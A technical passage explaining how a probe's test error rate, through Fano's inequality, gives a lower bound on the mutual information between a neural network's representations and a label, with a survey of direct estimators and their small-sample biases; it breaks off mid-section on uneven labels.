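# Bounding the information in neural network representations from finite samples with Fano's inequality and probes

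## What is measured when a network is probed

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal activations carry about some property of its input. When a network such as a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector for each position in the text, often with a few thousand numbers. A researcher freezes the network's weights, runs many inputs through the network and records the vector at one chosen layer and position. This vector is the representation, R. Each input also has a label, Y, which takes one of M values. The label might be a word's part of speech or the value that a prompt has assigned to a variable. The researcher then trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict Y from R. If the probe predicts well on inputs that were not used to train it, the representation carries information about the label. Estimating how much information it carries is harder,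 especially with only a few hundred test inputs.

The simplest probes are linear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write such a probe as ŷ = g(Wr + b). The matrix W and the offsets b turn the vector r into one score per label, and g (for classification, usually the softmax function) turns the scores into probabilities. The label with the highest probability is the probe's guess, Ŷ. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers in place of W.

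With 50 labels and a vector of 2,000 numbers, W has 100,000 adjustable weights. That is enough to fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even if their labels were random, so the researcher trains the probe on one part of the data and counts its errors on another. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) gives the same reason for splitting the data when decoding brain scans: testing a classifier on its own training data biases the measured error.

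In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight language models prompts that assign a word to a key, continue with filler text and a competing assignment, and then ask for the first key's word. The word came from about 50 candidates, so blind guessing succeeds about 2% of the time. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often named the wrong candidate. On those failures, a linear probe still recovered the right word 73.9% of the time from the last layer's activations at the position where the model was about to answer. This suggests that the information was there and the model failed to use it, but measuring how much information was there requires a definition of information.

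### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone has looked at the representation:

H(Y) = − Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the M labels.

The entropy of the labels is zero when one label is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log M, when all M labels are equally likely. It is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, is 0.693 nats. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, probed for part of speech in eleven languages. Their English data has 16 tags, which would have an entropy of 2.77 nats (4 bits) if they were equally likely. The actual entropy is 2.50 nats (3.61 bits) because some tags are much more common than others.

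Now let somebody see the representation. For each particular vector r, the labels have a new distribution p(y|r), and this distribution has an entropy of its own. The average of these entropies over all the vectors that occur is the conditional entropy, H(Y|R), the uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R).

The definition dates to Claude Shannon's 1948 work, and *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) starts from it as the natural way to formalize what a probe is meant to measure.

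For example, suppose a noun is singular or plural with equal probability, so H(Y) = log 2 = 0.693 nats (1 bit). Suppose also that R has a single coordinate, either low or high, which is low for 90% of singular nouns and high for 90% of plural ones. When the coordinate is low, the noun is singular with probability 0.9 and plural with probability 0.1, so the remaining entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. The same entropy remains when the coordinate is high, so H(Y|R) = 0.325 nats (0.47 bits). The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats (0.53 bits). Guessing the label from the coordinate is therefore right 90% of the time, even though the coordinate removes only a little over half of the uncertainty.

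In this balanced two-label case, mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of R for singular and plural nouns, as *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) notes. The divergence measures how little the two distributions overlap. It is zero when they are identical and one bit when they are completely separate.

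A frozen network usually computes its activations deterministically, so the probabilities in I(Y;R) come from the random draw of inputs. I(Y;R) therefore depends on the network, layer, position and population of inputs, and a different mix of prompts can change it while the network stays the same. It does not depend on how hard it is to extract the label from the vector, since H(Y|R) is the same whether a linear probe can do so or only an enormous computation could. Researchers dispute whether probing should aim to measure a quantity that ignores this difficulty, a question that belongs with the interpretation of linear probes.

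### Why a probe's success is evidence about the representation

The label, the input X, the representation and the probe's guess form a chain:

Y → X → R → Ŷ.

The network computes R from the input alone, and the probe computes its guess from R alone. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X) ≤ H(Y).

No computation on R can increase the information it carries about Y. A guess Ŷ computed from R adds nothing about Y once R is known, so R and Ŷ together carry exactly I(Y;R). This total also equals I(Y;Ŷ), the information Ŷ carries by itself, plus whatever R adds once Ŷ is known. The added part cannot be negative, so I(Y;Ŷ) is at most I(Y;R).

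This is why any decoder's success counts as evidence. If a probe's predictions on new items depend statistically on the labels, R carries at least as much information about the labels as the predictions do, whether the probe is linear or deep, well trained or badly trained. A bad probe loses some of the information in R. In the singular-or-plural case, a probe that outputs "singular" for low values and "plural" for high ones preserves all 0.368 nats, while a probe that always outputs "singular" preserves none, although R is the same in both cases. A failed probe therefore establishes very little, because low accuracy may come from an absence of information or from a probe too weak to find it, as Barez and colleagues caution.

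Barez and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the representation contains no information about the label. This can certainly happen on the training data, but Fano's inequality implies that it can happen on fresh test items only by luck, which matters mainly when there are few of them. Barez and colleagues seem to accept this, since they attribute the most extreme version of the illusion, where a probe constructs the property out of random noise, to limited test sets.

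The inequality requires the chain to be intact. If some test items were also in the training set, the probe's weights contain a trace of their labels, so its guess depends on Y by a second route and we can't infer anything about R from its accuracy. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, extends the chain through the layers of a feed-forward network, so that I(Y;R) cannot increase from one layer to the next. This ordering applies to whole layers, but information in a language model also moves between positions, so it can increase with depth at a single position. In Karim's experiment, a probe at the answering position got 1.9% right on the embedding layer, 8.3% halfway up and 73.9% at the last layer. The embedding at that position depends only on the prompt's final token, which is the same whatever word the key holds, and later layers bring the word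 over from elsewhere in the prompt.

A computation loses no information if it gives every distinct input a distinct output, because it can in principle be undone. The data processing inequality then becomes an equality. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into one vector per word. On the mild assumption that no two of these vectors are ever identical, the vectors carry exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

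### Information about the label and information about the input

I(Y;R) behaves very differently from I(X;R), the information that the representation carries about the whole input, though the two are easy to confuse. I(Y;R) cannot exceed H(Y), which is finite for any finite set of labels. When the input fully determines the label, as a prompt determines the value of a key, I(Y;X) equals H(Y). *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) assumes this for classification in general. Under this assumption, H(Y) − I(Y;R) is the information about the label that was in the input but is missing from the representation at the chosen layer and position.

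I(X;R) has no such ceiling. Geiger reports that it is infinite in deterministic networks with many common activation functions when the inputs vary continuously. Treating the items of a dataset as the only possible inputs makes it finite, but then almost any network maps distinct items to distinct vectors, and I(X;R) is the logarithm of the number of items. For 400 items that is 5.99 nats, at nearly every layer and for nearly any weights, so the value cannot be used to learn anything about the network. Geiger argues that much of the conflicting evidence on whether networks "compress" their inputs during training comes from estimates that, for this reason, reflect the geometry of the activations and the settings of the estimator. The bounds in the following sections concern only I(Y;R).

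### Why not just report the accuracy

Accuracy is easier to compute than information and is widely understood, but the same accuracy can correspond to very different amounts of information. In the balanced singular-or-plural task, a probe's guess carries 0.37 nats if the probe is right 90% of the time. If 90% of the nouns are singular, a probe can reach the same accuracy by always answering "singular", and its guess carries no information. With 50 equally likely labels and wrong guesses spread evenly over the other 49, a guess at 90% accuracy carries 3.20 nats.

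*100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) discusses the probe that always picks the majority label as an instance of the "accuracy paradox", and also reports the problem in a real competition, where teams used magnetic recordings of the brain to work out which of five kinds of video a person was watching. The winning entry got 68.0% right. An entry that got 62.2% right transmitted slightly more information about the video (0.71 nats against 0.66, by the figures in the paper's table) because its mistakes tended to stay within the right group of short or long clips. These values come from observed frequencies, with no allowance for sampling error, so the difference of 0.05 nats may not be real, but such a reversal is possible.

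Accuracy also depends on choices that have little to do with the representation. Zheng and Benjamini point out that an experimenter can make a decoding task easy by grouping the stimuli into a few coarse classes. They mention a meta-analysis that tried to correct for this by scoring each study as (accuracy − chance) / chance, a formula that had no theoretical justification. It gives odd scores, such as 1 for a perfect two-label decoder and 34 for a 50-label decoder with 70% accuracy.

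Even within one task, equal gains in accuracy can add different amounts of information. For two balanced labels with errors split equally between them, a rise from 50% to 59% adds about 0.02 bits, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 0.39. At 99%, the total is still only 0.92 bits (0.64 nats), as *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) notes.

Mutual information puts all of these cases on one scale, so differences between two systems are meaningful, but its maximum depends on the task. A two-label task can yield at most 0.69 nats, however good the representation, so I(Y;R) should be reported with H(Y).

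### The running example

Suppose that a researcher probes for a label with 50 equally likely values. The label's entropy is H(Y) = log 50 = 3.91 nats (5.64 bits). After training, the researcher fixes the probe and tests it on 400 new items, drawn independently of one another and of the training data. It gets 280 right, an accuracy of 70%, where blind guessing would get about 8 right. The task is close to the one that Karim and colleagues set, but they scored the probe only on trials where the model had failed, and among those trials the 50 words need not be equally likely. A test set of this size is realistic. The Marathi part-of-speech test set in the study by Pimentel and colleagues has 412 words.

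I(Y;R) cannot exceed H(Y), which is 3.91 nats, whatever the data. The probe's 280 correct guesses, where chance would produce 8, practically rule out a value of zero. Narrowing this range further requires dealing with two unknowns. First, the probe's true error rate, ε, could be somewhat higher or lower than the 30% observed in the sample. Second, even an exact value of ε would not determine I(Y;R), because the wrong guesses might be concentrated on a few alternatives or spread over all 49. Fano's inequality deals with the second unknown by assuming the least informative pattern of errors that ε allows, which turns an error rate into a lower bound on I(Y;R).

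The definition of I(Y;R) is simple, but it is hard to apply directly to the researcher's 400 pairs of vector and label. It requires the distribution of labels given each vector, and in 400 vectors of a few thousand coordinates each, probably no vector occurs twice.

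## Why mutual information is hard to estimate directly from few samples

The most direct estimate of I(Y;R) replaces each probability in the definition with an observed frequency. This plug-in estimate is useless on raw activations. If all 400 vectors differ, each one occurs with exactly one label, so the estimate of H(Y|R), the uncertainty about the label given the vector, is zero. The estimate of I(Y;R) is then the entropy of the observed labels, about 3.85 nats in the running example. Vectors of random numbers would give the same result. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) describes this failure for recordings from neurons.

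A direct method therefore has to pool vectors that are similar but not identical. The main methods differ in how they define similarity.

### Counting in bins

The oldest approach sorts the vectors into K bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each label. For a single activation, the bins can be intervals. For 2,000 activations, even two intervals per coordinate would make 2^2000 bins, so researchers usually group whole vectors into clusters instead. The bin number, Z, is computed from R, so the data-processing inequality gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;R). The exact value of I(Y;Z) would therefore be a lower bound on I(Y;R), but the plug-in estimate of I(Y;Z) is usually too high, and with few samples it can exceed I(Y;R).

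The excess comes from a bias in entropy. Suppose a variable has m possible values with probabilities p_i, and they occur with frequencies f_i in N samples. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, splits the error of the plug-in entropy into two sums:

(plug-in entropy) − (true entropy) = Σ (p_i − f_i) log p_i − Σ f_i log(f_i/p_i).

The sum containing p_i − f_i is zero on average because f_i equals p_i on average. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the frequencies from the probabilities, which is never negative, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. Intuitively, chance makes some values more common in the sample than others, so the sample looks more predictable than the population.

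When N is large, the divergence is close to half of Σ (f_i − p_i)²/p_i. The variance of f_i is p_i(1 − p_i)/N, so this chi-square sum averages Σ (1 − p_i)/N = (m − 1)/N. The entropy bias is therefore about −(m − 1)/(2N).

Mutual information combines three entropies, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y,Z), for variables with M, K and KM possible values. Adding up their biases gives

[−(M − 1) − (K − 1) + (KM − 1)] / (2N) = (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2N).

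Treves and Panzeri derived this kind of correction for neural recordings in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*. With two bins, two labels and 400 items, the bias is about 0.001 nats, which is negligible. With 50 clusters, 50 labels and the same number of items, the formula gives a bias of 3.00 nats, while the largest possible mutual information is 3.91 nats.

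### Corrections, and where they break down

One remedy is to correct for the bias. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m̂ − 1)/(2N) to each plug-in entropy, where m̂ is the number of values that occurred in the sample. Panzeri and Treves found that the bias in information depends on how many combinations of bin and label have non-zero probability. If there are C of them, the leading term is (C − K − M + 1)/(2N), which reduces to the formula above, (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2N), when C = KM.

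C is unknown, however. Assuming that all KM combinations are possible overestimates the bias when many are impossible, and counting only the occupied ones underestimates it when data are scarce. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate C with a Bayesian procedure. In their simulations with 16 stimuli and 16 bins, the corrected estimate was as precise with about 16 trials per stimulus as the uncorrected estimate was with 256.

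The running example has 8 items per label. The table below gives the calculated average results for 400 items and 50 equally probable clusters in two extreme cases.

| Estimate, in nats | Clusters unrelated to labels | Each cluster matches one label |
|---|---|---|
| True value of I(Y;Z) | 0 | 3.91 |
| Plug-in | 1.81 | 3.85 |
| Plug-in minus (K−1)(M−1)/(2N) | −1.19 | 0.85 |
| Miller–Madow, from occupied combinations | 1.48 | 3.91 |
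| Plug-in minus its value with shuffled labels | 0.00 | 2.04 |

When the clusters are unrelated to the labels, the plug-in estimate is still 1.81 nats, although the true value is zero. The formula gives 3.00, which is also wrong, because it assumes that the frequencies are close to the probabilities, and 400 items can fill at most 400 of the 2,500 combinations. The Miller–Madow correction works when each cluster matches a label, but it leaves most of the error when clusters and labels are unrelated.

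The last row shows a popular procedure that randomly reassigns the labels, recomputes the estimate and subtracts the result from the original estimate. Shuffling is a sensible test for dependence, but it is a poor correction here because it creates combinations that never occur in the real data, an objection Panzeri and Treves raise. No correction in the table works in both columns, and the researcher does not know in advance which column is closer to the truth.

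The plug-in estimate in the right-hand column is slightly too low. Paninski points out that plug-in estimates of information are not always biased upward, contrary to a common claim. If each cluster determines the label, only 50 combinations of cluster and label are possible, and the only remaining bias comes from the usual underestimate of H(Y).

Paninski also shows why such errors are easy to miss. The plug-in entropy varies little from sample to sample even when it is far from the true value, so repeating the experiment gives nearly the same wrong answer with small error bars. If N and m grow together at a fixed ratio, the estimate converges to a wrong value. When N is far below m, the Miller–Madow correction adds back only half a nat, and the jackknife (which recomputes the estimate with each item left out in turn) adds back about one. For example, a uniform variable with 500 values has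 an entropy of 6.21 nats, but the plug-in estimate from 10 samples cannot exceed log 10 = 2.30 nats.

Better estimators exist. Paninski's *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples* proves that some estimator converges to the true entropy even when N/m, the ratio of samples to bins, stays bounded. But this result describes the limit as N and m both grow, so it does not give a researcher with 400 items an error bar.

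Using fewer bins reduces the bias but loses information. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many bins as there are trials per stimulus, which here means 8 clusters. The estimate could then never exceed log 8 = 2.08 nats, however good the representation is. Keeping 50 labels apart requires at least 50 bins, and by their rule that takes about 50 items per label, or about 2,500 in total.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

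Binning can mislead even without sampling error. The best-known case concerns information-bottleneck theory, which describes learning as a trade-off between keeping information about the label and discarding information about the input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained small networks on a task with only 4,096 possible inputs. They divided each unit's output into 30 intervals and calculated each layer's information about the input. This information rose early in training and then fell over a long second phase, which they called compression and linked to the networks' ability to generalize.

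The experiments used every possible input, so the estimates had no sampling error. The problem came from dividing the activations into intervals, or bins. A deterministic network assigns each input to one set of bins, so the binned information about the input equals the entropy of the binned activations, which falls as more inputs share the same bins. The hidden units used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, many outputs move close to those limits and collect in the end bins. The binned information then falls, although the exact activations may still distinguish every input.

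Andrew Saxe and colleagues made this case in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They reproduced the compression with tanh units but generally did not find it with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit, and the ReLU networks could still generalize. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of noise inside the network so that the information about the input became finite and could actually change. They observed compression in some of these noisy networks and traced it to activations of the same class clustering together. They argued that the earlier binned values had tracked this clustering.

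The original curves therefore reflected the geometry of the activations, as Geiger also concluded, and not a loss of information. A binned estimate of the information about a label also depends on the bins. If one layer's activations are twice as large as another's, intervals of fixed width divide them more finely, and the estimate can be higher for that layer even if I(Y;R) is the same for both.

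### Learned bins for language models

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) still used binning in *Internal Planning in Language Models* to study how far ahead a language model's hidden states carry information about its later output. They trained an autoencoder to compress a block of hidden states into a single vector, replace that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and reconstruct the original states from the entry. The entry's index, or code, serves as the bin. In one experiment on natural text, they reduced a block of about 7,700 numbers to one of 1,024 codes, and a single final-layer state of 512 numbers to one of 64. They then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together.

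On a synthetic grammar, the information about future tokens fell quickly with distance. On tasks that required a longer horizon, the states before the output contained more information about later tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare the values only within one setting, because the number of codes limits the information (to log 64 = 4.16 nats in the experiment above) and coarse codes discard an unknown part of it. They divide each value by the largest in its experiment, which makes curves easier to compare but does not remove an additive bias. Such a bias would make a fall look shallower than it is.

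With 1,024 and 64 codes, the standard formula gives a bias of 1,023 × 63/(2N), or about 32,000/N nats, where N is the number of sampled pairs. The bias is 0.32 nats for 100,000 pairs and drops below 0.01 only beyond 3 million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe their samples as very large compared with the number of codes. They also compared the plug-in estimate, usually with Panzeri and Treves's correction, against an estimator by Paninski that minimizes a bound on the worst-case error. The two gave essentially the same values, which is reassuring. But their appendix prints the bias with a minus sign and adds the correction, so anyone reusing the formula should reverse both signs.

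The method avoids training a probe on labels. Its developers consider this an advantage because a probe's score depends on both what the states contain and what the probe can learn. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the states, so its codes may omit a feature that accounts for little of the states' variation, even if that feature determines the label. A low estimate can therefore mean that the codebook lost the information, just as a low probe score can mean that the probe was too weak. The method also needs far more data than the 400 items in the running example.

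### Distances between neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt the size of each bin to the data. The best known is by Alexander Kraskov and colleagues (2004). Holmes and Nemenman (2019) report in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* that it works in practice for a wide class of distributions, although no estimator can work well for every distribution.

Brian Ross adapted the idea to discrete labels in 2014. For each item, one finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the items with the same label, then counts the number n of items with any label within that distance. If N_y items share the label, the item contributes approximately

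log [(k/N_y) / (n/N)].

This compares the fraction of same-label items that fall in the neighbourhood with the fraction of all items that do. The estimate is the average over items, with a small adjustment for finite counts. The running example has about 8 items per label. With k = 3, the ball around an item extends to its third same-label neighbour. If the ball contains only those three neighbours, the ratio is (3/8)/(3/400) = 50, and the item contributes log 50 = 3.91 nats. If the ball contains 150 of the 400 items, the ratio is 1 and the item contributes zero.

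The method assumes that the probabilities hardly change within each ball, which is reasonable in a few dimensions, where the balls are small. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the distance between two vectors can come from coordinates unrelated to the label. Suppose one coordinate separates singular from plural nouns and 1,999 others of similar size contain only noise. An item's nearest neighbours are then almost as likely to have the other label, so the estimate will be close to zero even though the label is easy to predict from that one coordinate.

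In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that if each of d coordinates has range A and the distribution has features of size a, the number of samples must be much greater than (A/a)^d. When A/a is only 2, this means far more than 1,000 samples for 10 dimensions and far more than a million for 20. They put the practical limit of traditional methods at around 10 dimensions.

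Compressing the vectors first can make estimation much easier. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection so that the two images shared a known amount of information about their classes, from zero to 2.3 nats. A trained network had reduced each photograph to a short vector. With 16 numbers per photograph, the Kraskov estimator's error was at most 0.01 nats. With 512, it did not finish within the time limit. Another nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value at every setting of the 16-number test, as it would if it had always estimated zero. So even when one method works in 16 dimensions, a closely related one may not.

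### Neural estimators

Neural estimators learn which differences between vectors matter. MINE (short for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, 2018) trains a network T, known as a critic, to assign high scores to real pairs of vector and label and low scores to shuffled ones. For any critic,

I(Y;R) ≥ E[T(R,Y)] − log E[exp T(R,Y′)],

where Y′ is a label drawn independently of R. The two sides are equal when T(r,y) is log p(y|r)/p(y), so training pushes the right-hand side up towards the true value.

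The inequality holds for exact averages, but the second average is hard to estimate because the exponential can make it depend almost entirely on rare shuffled pairs with very high scores. If the sample contains none of these pairs, the estimated average is too small and the bound is too large. Training and evaluating the critic on the same few hundred pairs adds to this error, because the critic can memorize which label belongs to which vector.

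InfoNCE, introduced in the same year, compares pairs within a batch. For each vector, it exponentiates the scores of all B labels in the batch and calculates the share of the total that belongs to the vector's own label. The estimate is log B plus the average logarithm of this share. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the estimate cannot exceed log B. Abdelaleem and colleagues show it levelling off near 7 bits (4.85 nats) with batches of 128, however much information there is. In the running example, batches of 32 would cap it at 3.47 nats, below the 3.91 that a perfect representation would carry. The ceiling makes InfoNCE more stable than MINE, but an estimate near log B mainly reflects the batch size.

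Foresti and colleagues tested MINE and InfoNCE on pairs of single numbers from a range of distributions with known mutual information. With 500 samples, the average error was around 1.5 to 1.8 nats for both methods. With 10,000 samples, InfoNCE's error fell to about 1.1 nats, while MINE barely improved. These averages include tests with high mutual information, where such methods are weakest, and the errors were smaller when mutual information was low. Still, an estimate that was off by 1.5 nats would be too inaccurate to be useful for a label with 3.91 nats of entropy.

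High dimension alone was less of a problem. On the CIFAR-10 vectors, both methods stayed within 0.05 nats of the true value in both 16 and 512 dimensions. On raw images of handwritten digits that shared information about their class, MINE was off by 0.24 to 0.40 nats. When the shared information was in the brightness of the images, MINE's error grew with the amount of information and reached 2.30 nats. Foresti and colleagues also report a complete failure on raw CIFAR-10 photographs. They conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which might be expected to learn a compression themselves.

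The benchmark also included generative estimators, which train diffusion models of the data and compare them. These did best in high dimensions with a lot of information, but they were the least efficient with small samples and tended to overestimate. One version estimated about 4 nats between 16-dimensional vectors that shared no information. No type of estimator did best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour estimators did best in low dimensions, critics on compact learned features, and generative models when there was a lot of information and a lot of data.

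Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that a small sample can be enough if the two variables are related in only a few dimensions, because the amount of data required depends on that number, which can be far smaller than the number of dimensions measured. Their protocol stops training the critic early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, checks how the result changes with sample size, extrapolates it and attaches a confidence interval. On synthetic data with 500 coordinates, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. The protocol also flags estimates that fail its checks, which most methods cannot do.

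A probed representation might have the required low-dimensional structure. All the information that a vector r has about a 50-valued label y is in the 50 probabilities p(y|r), which have 49 degrees of freedom, and a few directions could often be enough to capture it. But nobody knows in advance whether this is true for a given layer and label. The confidence interval also depends on this structure, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every distribution.

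### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on the lower bounds that any estimator can guarantee for mutual information. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number that, whatever the distribution, is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. A guaranteed bound can therefore grow only logarithmically with the number of samples, however large the true mutual information is.

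The idea of the proof is easiest to see for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, of which mutual information is a special case. Suppose that p is known exactly and q only through N samples. Build a decoy distribution by mixing a little of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

The decoy is at least p/N everywhere, so the divergence of p from q̃ is at most ln N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, N samples from the decoy include none from the added part. Such samples are indistinguishable from samples of q. The method must be correct for the decoy, so it must usually return at most ln N on these samples, and therefore also on samples from q.

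For mutual information in general, McAllester and Stratos use the fact that it can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on entropy. Their decoy keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability over a limited number of others, on the order of N². Rare values almost never occur twice among N samples under either distribution, so the pattern of repetitions doesn't help tell the two apart. The decoy's entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, which gives the limit. They also report an error in the original MINE paper, whose guarantee of accuracy from a modest number of samples contradicts this result.

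The limit hardly matters for 50 labels, because I(Y;R) cannot exceed 3.91 nats, while with 400 samples ln N is 5.99 and 2 ln N + 5 is 17. It matters more for a label that ranges over a 50,000-word vocabulary, whose entropy can be as high as 10.8 nats. With 10,000 samples, neither a plug-in estimate nor InfoNCE with all the samples in a single batch can exceed ln N, which is 9.2 nats. The decoy argument puts the same limit on guaranteed bounds of MINE's type if they rely on 10,000 independent shuffled pairs. None of these methods could therefore show that a representation carries all of the information about a label with 10.8 nats of entropy. The general theorem does not rule out a better method, because its limit of 2 ln N + 5 is 23.4 nats.

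The theorem covers methods that assume nothing about the distribution, but a researcher who runs a probing experiment often knows part of it. If she made the 50 labels equally likely, H(Y) is log 50 and does not have to be estimated. She then needs only an upper bound on H(Y|R) to get a lower bound on I(Y;R). McAllester and Stratos point out that their limit does not apply to upper bounds on entropy, because any model that predicts well on new samples provides one. A probe is such a model, and its error rate on new items is enough to bound the remaining uncertainty about the label.

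## Turning a probe's error rate into a bound on information with Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about a label can remain after somebody has seen a guess with a given error rate. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s while teaching a seminar on information theory at MIT. His subject was communication over noisy channels, where a receiver has to guess which message the sender chose. A probe is in the receiver's position, with R as the received signal. If its guess Ŷ is wrong with probability ε and the label has M possible values, then

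H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(ε) + ε log(M − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain the inequality in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* as a procedure for finding the label from the guess. We first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer has entropy h(ε). If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction ε of the time, we then ask which of the other M − 1 labels is correct, and that answer has entropy at most log(M − 1).

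### The proof

Let E equal 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right, so that H(E) = h(ε). By the chain rule, the entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus the entropy that the other still has once the first is known. Applying the rule to Y and E in both orders, with the guess known throughout, gives

H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(Y|Ŷ) + H(E|Y,Ŷ)

H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(E|Ŷ) + H(Y|E,Ŷ).

Anyone who knows both the label and the guess knows whether they match, so H(E|Y,Ŷ) is zero. Equating the two expansions leaves

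H(Y|Ŷ) = H(E|Ŷ) + H(Y|E,Ŷ).

Nothing is lost up to this point. The inequality comes from replacing each term on the right with the largest value it could have.

The term H(E|Ŷ) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right once the guess is known. Knowing the guess cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(E|Ŷ) ≤ H(E) = h(ε).

The term H(Y|E,Ŷ) is an average over right and wrong guesses:

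H(Y|E,Ŷ) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε H(Y|Ŷ,E=1) ≤ ε log(M − 1).

After a right guess the label equals the guess and no uncertainty remains. After a wrong one the label is among M − 1 others, and the entropy of M − 1 possibilities is at most log(M − 1). (If the probe may also answer "don't know", all M labels remain possible after that answer, and log M has to replace log(M − 1).)

Adding the two limits gives Fano's inequality, and subtracting both sides from H(Y) turns it into a lower bound on I(Y;Ŷ). The probe computes its guess from R alone, so the data-processing inequality gives I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ), and therefore

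I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1).

This is the Fano bound. Its proof makes no assumption about the number of coordinates in R, the distribution of the vectors or the type of probe, so the bound avoids the problems of direct estimation. However, H(Y) and ε must describe the same population of inputs, so Karim and colleagues treat the value they calculate from their probe's accuracy on the model's failures as only a proxy.

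### The running example

Suppose the researcher knew that the probe's error rate was exactly 0.30. The uncertainty about whether a guess is right is then h(0.30) = 0.61 nats. Finding the label after a wrong guess takes up to log 49 = 3.89 nats, and this happens 30% of the time, which adds 1.17. The bound is

I(Y;R) ≥ 3.91 − 0.61 − 1.17 = 2.13 nats (3.08 bits).

I(Y;R) therefore lies between 2.13 nats and its maximum of 3.91.

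When all M labels are equally likely, H(Y) is log M. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, use a form of the inequality that, for such labels, becomes

I(Y;R) ≥ ε log[ε/(1 − 1/M)] + (1 − ε) log[(1 − ε)/(1/M)].

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probe's error and success rates from those of blind guessing, which is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M. In the running example it is 0.30 log(0.30/0.98) + 0.70 log(0.70/0.02) = 2.13 nats, as before.

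This form also leads to a shorter proof. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of label and guess and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Recording only whether the guess matches the label discards detail, which cannot increase the divergence. The probability of a match is 1 − ε under the joint distribution and 1/M under independence.

Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler bound for equally likely labels, (1 − ε) log M − log 2. It follows from replacing h(ε) with its maximum, log 2, and log(M − 1) with log M. The table compares the two bounds in nats.

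| Error rate ε | 50 labels, Fano bound | 50 labels, simpler bound | 2 labels, Fano bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.91 | 3.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.98 | 0 | −0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The simpler bound is only slightly weaker than the full form for error rates in the middle of the range, but it is much weaker near either end and is never positive for two labels. Scarlett and Cevher warn that the full form should be used in those cases. Since the full form is just as easy to compute, a researcher with a measured error rate has no reason to use the simpler one.

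For 50 labels, the Fano bound falls steadily as the error rate ε rises from zero to 0.98, the error rate of blind guessing. Overstating ε within this range only lowers the bound, so a researcher whose limited test set shows only that ε is below some value can use that value in the bound.

### Uneven labels

If some labels are more common than others, H(Y) is smaller and the same accuracy implies less information. Suppose 90% of items have one label and 10% have another, and the probe is right 92% of the time. With two labels, log(M − 1) is zero, so the bound is

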